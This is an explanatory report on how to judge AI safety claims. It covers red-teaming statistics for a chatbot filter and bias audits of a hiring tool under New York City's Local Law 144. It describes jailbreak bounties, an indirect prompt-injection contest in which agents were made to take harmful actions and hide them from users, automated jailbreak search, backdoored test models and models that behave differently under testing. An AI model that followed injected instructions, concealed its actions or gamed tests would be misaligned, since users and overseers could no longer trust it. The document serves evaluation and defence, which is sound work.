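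A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic's example is a model that finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. Finding it would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect it, but today every scanner finds it. The same rule would suit Entry A, where an answer that repeats a safety leaflet shouldn't count as much as a working recipe.

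### Anthropic's public test and its successors

Before its public test, Anthropic tried its filters on a selected group. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, an estimated 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Nobody found one that worked on all ten requests. But these prototype filters would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chatbot, so the result showed what a very strict filter could withstand but not whether customers would accept such a filter.

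The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the filters, and the task was to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of effort.

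Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the test had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that no one had succeeded.

Conditions in the public test favoured the attackers in some ways. The automatic grader gave them quick feedback, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. With a live system, it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the system. But the test lasted only a week, and a determined attacker may have months.

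Anthropic's later tests, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, measured how much effort it took to break successive filters. Four universal jailbreaks against the older system had taken an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. Against a redesigned filter that reads each answer together with the request, testers found one universal jailbreak after 100 hours. They spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding any, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These results were better than those of the 2025 test, and the final version disrupted customers far less than the first prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate.

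### A public contest for AI agents

Many red teams have since moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that read emails, browse websites and take actions for a user. The attacker is often a third party who hides instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government testers from the UK and US. The contest had 41 scenarios, 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool.

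To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. A program checked the action and an AI judge checked the message. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants would not all target one famous brand.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. A report that gives only one overall success rate should specify whether it is based on attempts or submissions.

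Contestants succeeded at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so they had not run out of working attacks when it closed. They also knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the agent's conversation with the user before the attack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single opportunity. An attacker who can adapt over several exchanges might do better.

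Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a round that began in October 2026 tests agents in the software that companies use in production. This is closer to what the imaginary company would need to know if it let its chatbot send emails. Kahn reports that this round offers $300,000 in prizes.

### Experts, bounties, software and government testers

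Automated attacks are the cheapest option and the easiest to repeat. Timm and colleagues describe how FAR.AI's software combined 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, into complete attacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous subject. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding each universal attack cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the combinations were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal attack on either model this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

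Experts did far better with the same building blocks. Of the 500 combinations they guided, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. But they mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search rather than finding new kinds. Random search therefore seems to be good at showing where a model is weak, but it badly underestimates how weak. The software also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that an attack success rate may not be reproducible from one session to the next, so one automated run is not enough.

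Expert teams can find jailbreaks that a bounty misses. Bounty hunters did not find a universal jailbreak for one of the filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but experts outside the bounty found several with automated tools and substantial effort. Such experts are scarce. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to try.

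Bounties bring in people a company would not have thought to hire. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Bounties can also be cheap. Anthropic paid $95,000 for its invited exercise, or about $20 for each estimated hour, not counting its own staff and computing costs. But participants choose what to attack and when to stop, and in the agent contest a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If a bounty attracts no reports, the reason may be that no skilled people took part.

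A bounty can stay open for as long as the system is in use, and AISI suggests bounties as one way to keep measuring risk after release. Anthropic runs a standing bounty on its deployed safeguards and also uses it to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

Government testers can make comparisons between developers that the developers can't. In the agent contest, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on those that anyone can download. AISI and CAISI, the US centre for testing advanced AI, received the attacks on every model. NIST, which announced CAISI's part in the work, considers such contests a unique way to assess how well AI systems resist attacks. According to Quartz, Anthropic has promised some government partners more early access to its future models. However, a government test of a new model would not cover a filter that another company later adds to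 its chatbot.

The imaginary company could meet most of Entry A's needs with monthly automated attacks and a few hired experts who focus on the weak points those attacks reveal. A bounty would be worth adding once the company has someone to read the reports and act on them.

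## How much a red-team result proves

If a red team gets poison instructions out of Entry A's chatbot and can do it again, it has shown that the filter can fail, and no number of later unsuccessful attempts changes that. Finding nothing shows much less, because the filter may have a weakness that nobody tested. A clean result only puts a likely upper limit on how often the filter fails, and that limit depends on how many attempts the testers made and what they tried.

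Repeating a successful attack matters because a single success may be a grading mistake or a temporary software fault. Even a reproduced success doesn't show how often the control fails. A filter might miss one request in ten or one in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose the filter misses a proportion p of dangerous requests, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The filter stops any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and it stops all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, testers set that probability to 5%:

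(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves:

p ≈ 3 / n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version of the rule of three to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a system fails on none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%.

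Entry A's claim allows a 2% success rate, so 149 independent attempts with no successes would be enough to support that part of it. The earlier worked example, in which 10 of 500 attempts succeeded, gives weaker support because the measured rate is exactly 2% but the 95% upper bound is about 3.4%. The upper bound stays below 2% only if at most 4 of the 500 attempts succeed. The company should decide before the test whether its threshold applies to the measured rate or to the upper bound.

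### How often a weak filter passes

Kaur uses "false certification" to mean a clean result from a system that does fail. A filter that misses one request in 1,000 would stop all 520 test prompts 59% of the time, since 0.999^520 = 0.59. A filter that misses one in 100 would stop them all only 0.5% of the time, and one that misses one in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence that the filter's miss rate is below one in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below one in 10,000.

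Rare failures matter when many people use a system. If 1,000 people a month ask Entry A's chatbot for dangerous help, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means that about one of them gets it each month. The problem is much bigger for large developers, whose models may behave well in a small trial but still give out dangerous information once they handle billions of requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution to this problem. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did so once. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes a related approach.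 A prompt with no failures in a few tries may still fail on a later one, so the paper uses the early results to choose which prompts to try many more times.

### Weighing a clean result with a likelihood ratio

A clean result is evidence for a good filter only if a bad filter would have been less likely to produce it. Kaur compares the two possibilities with two probabilities. The first, q1, is the chance that one trial succeeds if the control is bad. The second, q0, is the chance that it succeeds if the control is good. The likelihood ratio for a clean result over n independent trials is:

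Likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

The updated odds that the control is bad are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the control is good, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a bad filter misses 1 request in 100 and a good one misses 1 in 200. The bad filter is only 0.07 times as likely as the good one to get through 520 trials without a miss, so someone who started out 50% sure that the filter was bad should now be about 7% sure. If the miss rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the same result only lowers the 50% to about 44%.

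Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team beats a bad control 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If that team tries once and fails, the ratio of the probability of that result under a bad control to its probability under a good one is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence, if a bad control failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a good one on 1 in 2,000.

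The gap between q1 and q0 matters more than how often the team succeeds. A team that succeeds 90% of the time against both good and bad controls has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.1, or 1, so its results are no evidence of which kind it faced, however many times it tries. This could happen if Entry A's testers were chemists who filled every gap in the chatbot's answers themselves. If a team beats bad controls 90% of the time and good ones 85% of the time, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than a single failure by the expert team.

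By the same arithmetic, a test that finds a failure can still be evidence that the filter is good. Suppose a bad filter fails on 1 in 100 prompts and a good one on 1 in 200. In 520 prompts, testers should expect about five failures from the bad filter and two or three from the good one. If they see only one, the odds that they are testing the good filter rise about sevenfold. That failure proves that the filter can be beaten, and the company should fix it, but it doesn't disprove a claim that allows a 2% failure rate.

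### Checking that the test can find a flaw

The company can estimate q1 by testing a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, but it can't find q1 by inspecting its filter. Medical laboratories use positive controls too. They test a sample they know is infected, because a negative result means little if the test would have missed the infection anyway. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI version in which researchers build models with hidden backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) and check whether safety methods detect them.

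For Entry A, the company could copy the chatbot, alter the copy's filter so that it ignores requests in Welsh, and give the copy to several red teams without mentioning the fault. If 9 of 10 teams find the gap, q1 is roughly 0.9 for flaws of that kind. If only 3 do, q1 is roughly 0.3, and a clean result on the real chatbot is weak evidence that its filter has no such flaw. Even if a team never succeeds against a good filter, one failed campaign would then give a ratio of 0.7, which lowers a 50% suspicion of a flaw only to 41%.

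The unfiltered chatbot from the earlier comparison is a cruder positive control. It gave dangerous answers in 200 of 500 attempts, so the requests can elicit them, but noticing that a filter is missing is much easier than finding a gap in one that mostly works.

The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's 2026 report on its tests of that model, includes a clean red-team result and a rough check on it. Professional red-teamers tried indirect prompt injection while the model was browsing, in 129 scenarios with up to ten attempts each. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. With those safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 81 against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were evidently capable of working, so the clean result is stronger evidence for the safeguards than it would be alone.

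Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The planted flaw in a positive control may be easier to find than a real one, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can make q1 look higher than it is. Estimating q0 is even harder, because it requires a control the company already knows is good enough. When no good estimate of q0 exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, because this understates the strength of a clean result rather than exaggerating it.

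### What counts as one trial

The n in these formulas is the number of independent trials. When testers use a fixed list of prompts, each prompt can count as a trial. But an expert who sends 100 messages, changing each in response to the last answer, has run one trial, because the messages depend on each other. Kaur calls the whole sequence a campaign. A second trial requires a different tester or a fresh run of the attack software, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favour by counting every message as a trial.

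Anthropic's browsing test, in which no attack succeeded, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.23% if each of the 1,290 attempts counts as a trial, but 2.3% if each of the 129 scenarios does. The lower figure is a bound on the chance that a single attempt works, and it assumes that the ten attempts at each scenario are independent. The higher figure is a bound on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker would break within ten attempts, which is closer to what a company facing persistent attackers needs to know.

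The rule of three can also be applied to people. None of the roughly 183 participants in the invited exercise that Sharma and colleagues ran found a universal jailbreak, so up to 1.6% of similar people could still find one with similar effort. That limit is above the 1.2% of participants who cleared all eight questions in Anthropic's later public test, although the filters and rules were different.

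Testers must also count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 answers, but the card did not include how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which is what users encounter.

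### Prompts that fail together

Prompts on a fixed list are often less independent than they look, because their writers reuse templates. A filter that recognises one request disguised as a scene from a novel will probably recognise the next nine. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. With 25 prompts in each group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%, which would use up Entry A's whole allowance.

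This calculation is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final report. When a test does find failures, the margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a design effect of 1.5 widens a 95% interval by about 22.5%. For average scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a margin of error that treats a group's results as one observation if they always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

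The spread of successful attacks across scenarios also affects what the company should do about a failure. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attacks on the model's use of a computer screen succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. In a coding test, 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but in 13 of 40 scenarios. The first pattern suggests a narrow weakness that one repair might fix, while the second suggests a broad weakness.

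### Test prompts and real requests

A clean result on 30,000 independent prompts still applies only to requests like those prompts. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous requests to Entry A's chatbot arrive as photographs, the filter misses all of them, and the test contains only typed text. The test could find no failures even though the real failure rate was 10%, and adding more typed prompts would not reveal the problem.

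Kaur compared AdvBench and another public prompt set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This counts less against the test prompts than it might seem to, because most real queries are harmless and a good set of attacks should look different from them. Kaur acknowledges that the important comparison is with real attacks, but knows of no large public collection of them. Entry A's company has its own logs, which contain both the dangerous requests that the filter blocked and those it missed, though the company has to find the missed ones by means other than the filter.

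Attackers don't pick their requests at random, either. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, since a model may withstand all of them and fail against a new one. Some live tests with human attackers leave the same doubt. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract secrets from an AI assistant by email, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, fewer than 0.05% of attempts like these would work. Willison found the result encouraging but advised against deploying such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

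### How many trials a test needs

Kaur calculates how many independent trials a clean result needs to meet different standards:

| Standard | Failure rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter with this failure rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean result cuts the odds of a bad filter tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A clean result cuts those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

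In the last two rows, a bad filter has the failure rate shown and a good one fails half as often. Each time the failure rate falls tenfold, the number of trials needed rises about tenfold. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is plenty for the first column but too few for the other two.

A company can choose its row by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If relying on a bad filter would be 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, and the company initially considers the filter equally likely to be good or bad, Kaur's formula requires the hundredfold standard.

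Adding prompts eventually becomes impractical, and Kaur uses 100,000 as an illustrative limit. If the bad filter's failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result on that many prompts wouldn't halve the odds that the filter is bad. Kaur therefore recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such rare failures.

A company can't tell from the table which column it is in. Kaur assumed failure rates based on sparse published estimates, and warns that the exact percentages for the eight test sets depend on those assumptions. The broader conclusion, that current sets are adequate for failures around 1 in 100 and far too small for failures around 1 in 10,000, holds across the plausible range. The eight sets also measure different things. One tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The numbers would fall if adaptive attackers could find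 rare failures in fewer trials than the formulas imply, which Kaur treats as an open question.

### When two success rates can be compared

Companies often want to compare two rates, such as those of this year's filter and last year's, or of two suppliers' filters. This takes more trials than checking a single rate against a limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version, according to Kaur. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%.

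Using more prompts won't make two rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which depends on the attackers' goals, their resources and the definition of success. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately reflects the quantity it is supposed to measure.

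One study reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method, both against the same model. For its own method, the study generated 392 answers to each request, used software to pick the most promising one and counted a success if that answer was harmful. For the rival, it generated only one answer from the finished attack. An attack that works just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98), so the two percentages can't show which method is better.

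Repetition alone can make a red-team attack succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests 50 times to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak. They used a setting that made the answers more random, and their grader counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

For Entry A, a one-try success rate can be useful for judging the risk from a curious customer, and a many-try rate for judging the risk from a persistent attacker. But a supplier who can choose which rate to quote can report very different figures for the same system. In Anthropic's system card, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol have a success rate of 3.1% with one attempt and 20% within 15 attempts.

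The choice of requests can undermine the second condition. Those 160 requests came from an earlier study that described them as harmful, yet one is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a system is unsafe.

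### How grading errors change the rate

The other common problem with measurement validity is the grader, which is usually another AI model. Its errors have two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and specificity is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it correctly rejects. Together they determine the measured rate:

Measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

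Suppose 2% of attacks on Entry A's chatbot succeed, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The measured rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Out of 500 attempts, the grader would flag about 34 answers, and about 25 of these would be harmless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader tends to overstate low success rates, because it wrongly flags some of the many unsuccessful attempts, and to understate high ones.

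The error also distorts the comparison with the filter switched off. Without the filter, the true rate is 40%, and this grader would measure 39%, which is nearly right. The filter would then appear to be 1 − (0.067 / 0.39), or 83%, effective instead of 95%. The company might reject a filter that is as effective as claimed because of a grader that looks quite accurate.

Lee and colleagues recommend turning the formula round to recover the true rate:

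Corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected success rate here is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people grade some of the same answers, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a measured rate of 30% and a less accurate grader, it takes about 200 human-graded answers to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide would be useless for checking a 2% limit. When successes are rare, an expert can read all 34 flagged answers, plus a sample of the rest to look for successes the grader missed.

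A correction calculated on one system may be wrong for another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers beat two systems equally often, 50% of the time. The grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes a different mix of mistakes on each, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that even a small difference in the grader's errors can reverse a result. In its example, a real improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a decline of 0.25 points because the grader is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's answers.

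Jailbroken answers seem especially hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the graders did slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked last after a correction for false alarms. That attack generates many answers and keeps the one a grader scores as most harmful, so it also selects harmless answers that the grader wrongly scores as harmful.

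These results probably make graders look worse than they would in an ordinary test. People labelled only answers that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The graders and models are also old now. But on some requests in the study, nearly all the graders agreed and were wrong, so a second automated grader is a poor substitute for a person reading the answers.

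### Whether red teaming is "security theater"

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses some critics' charge that red teaming can become "mere security theater", which developers invoke whenever the public worries about AI. Developers can adjust the threat model to suit themselves, outsiders often lack the information to object, and no red team can find every remaining problem.

Kaur agrees with much of the criticism of current practice but rejects the view that the tests are close to worthless. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, that is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Anyone can calculate this before the test begins. A developer that commits in advance to the harm, the trial unit, the number of trials and the claim it hopes to support has much less room to adjust the test afterwards.

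This criticism applies more to how developers report their tests than to red teaming itself. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for prompts that fail together.

Some red teaming doesn't need these statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that serve as an "existence proof", which aim to find examples of harmful behaviour rather than measure how common it is. A reproduced jailbreak gives Entry A's owner something specific to fix, even if nobody knows its frequency. After a clean result on 520 independent prompts, the owner could write in the register that "the filter probably misses fewer than 0.57% of requests like these", but not that "the chatbot does not give out instructions for poisons".

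## How a bias audit of a deployed system is calculated

Entry B's claim is about decisions the screening tool has already made, so the company can check it against its own records. The impact ratio is simple to calculate, but it is harder to decide what to count and whether a gap between groups is too large to be due to chance.

### From records to an impact ratio

The auditor first defines which decision to audit. A tool recommends some applicants, a recruiter picks some of those for interview, and a manager hires a few, so the same job has three selection rates. Entry B's control acts on the tool's recommendations, but an audit of hires would also include the effects of the recruiter's and manager's choices.

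A bias audit may need to define what counts as a recommendation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. The vendor's models gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. In its own published results, pymetrics counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, but some employers sorted the scores into three or five bands. An employer that interviews only people in the top band needs the selection rates for that band.

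Next, the auditor gathers the logged outcomes for a stated period, including the job and tool version for each application. The auditor needs to know the job because US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact one job at a time. The logs also need cleaning. Bommasani and colleagues removed test models never used on real applicants, applications without a score, and near-identical duplicates.

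The auditor must also decide which applicants to include. Entry B's claim covers only those who met the job's written requirements, which leaves out people who had no chance of getting the job. But if a written requirement excludes one group more often than others, as the high-school diploma requirement did in *Griggs*, leaving out the people who didn't meet it hides that disparity.

The third step is to assign people to groups, usually based on what applicants report about themselves. Some don't answer, and the auditor should report how many people the calculation leaves out for this reason. The auditor should also group people by combinations of categories, such as race and sex. A tool could recommend women as often as men and Black applicants as often as white ones, yet recommend Black women less often than either Black men or white women.

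Suppose Entry B's audit covers 100 men and 100 women, and the tool recommended 50 of the men and 38 of the women:

Selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.50

Selection rate for women = 38 / 100 = 0.38

Impact ratio for women = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

This is below the company's threshold of 0.8.

### Testing whether the gap could be luck

A different 200 applicants might have produced a smaller gap, or none. To find out how easily luck could explain the result, the auditor supposes that the tool favours neither sex. The best estimate of the rate that men and women would then share is the pooled rate, p, which is everyone the tool recommended divided by everyone who applied. Here p is 88 / 200, or 0.44. The test statistic, z, compares the observed gap with the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

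z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

= (0.50 − 0.38) / √[0.44 × 0.56 × (1/100 + 1/100)]

= 0.12 / 0.070 ≈ 1.7

In the formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance produces a gap that large in either direction only about 5% of the time. Chance produces a gap as large as this one, where z is 1.7, about 9% of the time, so this result is not significant.

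With 1,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the impact ratio is still 0.76 but z rises to about 5.4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 10 million audits.

The impact ratio measures the size of the gap (its practical significance), while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. Either the gap or z can be large without the other. If the tool recommended 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z would be about 2.8, but the impact ratio would be 0.96 and few people would call the gap large. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

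A high z is evidence against equal rates, but it doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.84. With 100 in each, it runs from about 0.55 to 1.04, so the audit can't rule out either a severe problem or no problem. Reporting only "no significant difference" for the smaller audit hides this uncertainty. The same rates would have been statistically significant with about 132 people in each group.

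Entry B is also worded as a claim about 2026 applications. If the 200 applicants are all the qualified people who applied that year, the tool missed the 0.8 threshold, whatever the value of z. The significance test helps judge whether the tool would probably show a similar gap among next year's applicants.

The more groups and jobs an auditor compares, the more gaps will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues checked 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants and found it in 17.6% of them. After a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions, the figure was 10.6%. Using the group with the highest selection rate as the comparison adds to the problem, because its rate may be high partly by chance, especially if the group is small.

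### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, makes this calculation compulsory for some employers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rule covers tools whose output is the only basis for a hiring or promotion decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year.

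For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Under the rule, the calculation includes everyone who applied. Entry B's claim covers only qualified applicants, so the company would need a separate calculation for it.

Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. This works well if the employer interviews roughly the top half of applicants, but it can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the employer interviews the top 40, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median,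 giving an impact ratio of 1, even if the 40 interviewed were 30 men and 10 women. The ratio based on who was interviewed would be 0.33.

The required calculations do not include a significance test. In DCWP's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and four ethnic groups have impact ratios below 0.8. By the formula above, only the gap between white applicants (15 of 40 scored above the median) and Hispanic applicants (18 of 28) is significant.

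Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates, which may come from several employers. An employer may use test data, meaning any other data, only if there are too few records for "a statistically significant bias audit", and the published summary must explain why. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits under the law and found that 16% of the reports used test data. Some of those audits used scores from a random number generator, so they could not show how the tool treats candidates.

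The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for small groups are unstable. In another of DCWP's examples, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio even though it is the only one below 0.8 in the example. The summary must still include the group's size and selection rate and a reason for the omission, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

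Employers must publish the summary on their websites, including the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. They do not have to reach any particular ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers need not act on the results under the city's guidance. A company that wants to use the audit as a pass-or-fail test has to add its own threshold, as Entry B's claim does.

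Auditors' calculations also vary more than the rule allows. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

The audit rule seems not to have changed in 2026. In July, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page still listed the 2023 version. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and doesn't change the audits. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools because DCWP was becoming more aggressive, but the two proposed rules it mentions concern hidden fees and chatbots.

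Two pending proposals could affect employers' audits. A City Council bill would require third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the bill would also cover low-risk tools. In July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, proposed abolishing a form that employers file with it. The city's rule takes its racial and ethnic categories from that form, so the city could need its own definition.

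### Changing only the group marker

An impact ratio of 0.76 doesn't show why the tool recommended fewer women. Testers can check one possible reason with a paired-input test. They make two copies of an application, change only a marker of group membership, such as the first name, in one of them, and compare the results. Researchers have long sent invented applications to human employers for a similar purpose. In the largest such study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms.

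Software is easier to test this way than a recruiter, who might notice two nearly identical applications. Many screening tools also always give the same answer to the same input, so any difference within a pair must come from the marker. If a tool's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's can, the tester has to submit each copy several times.

Suppose the company runs 1,000 pairs through a copy of Entry B's tool. The tool recommends both versions of 270 applications and neither version of 690. It recommends only the man's version of 30 and only the woman's version of 10. Pairs with matching results are no evidence of which sex the tool favours, so the usual test for paired data, McNemar's test, uses only the other 40:

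z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

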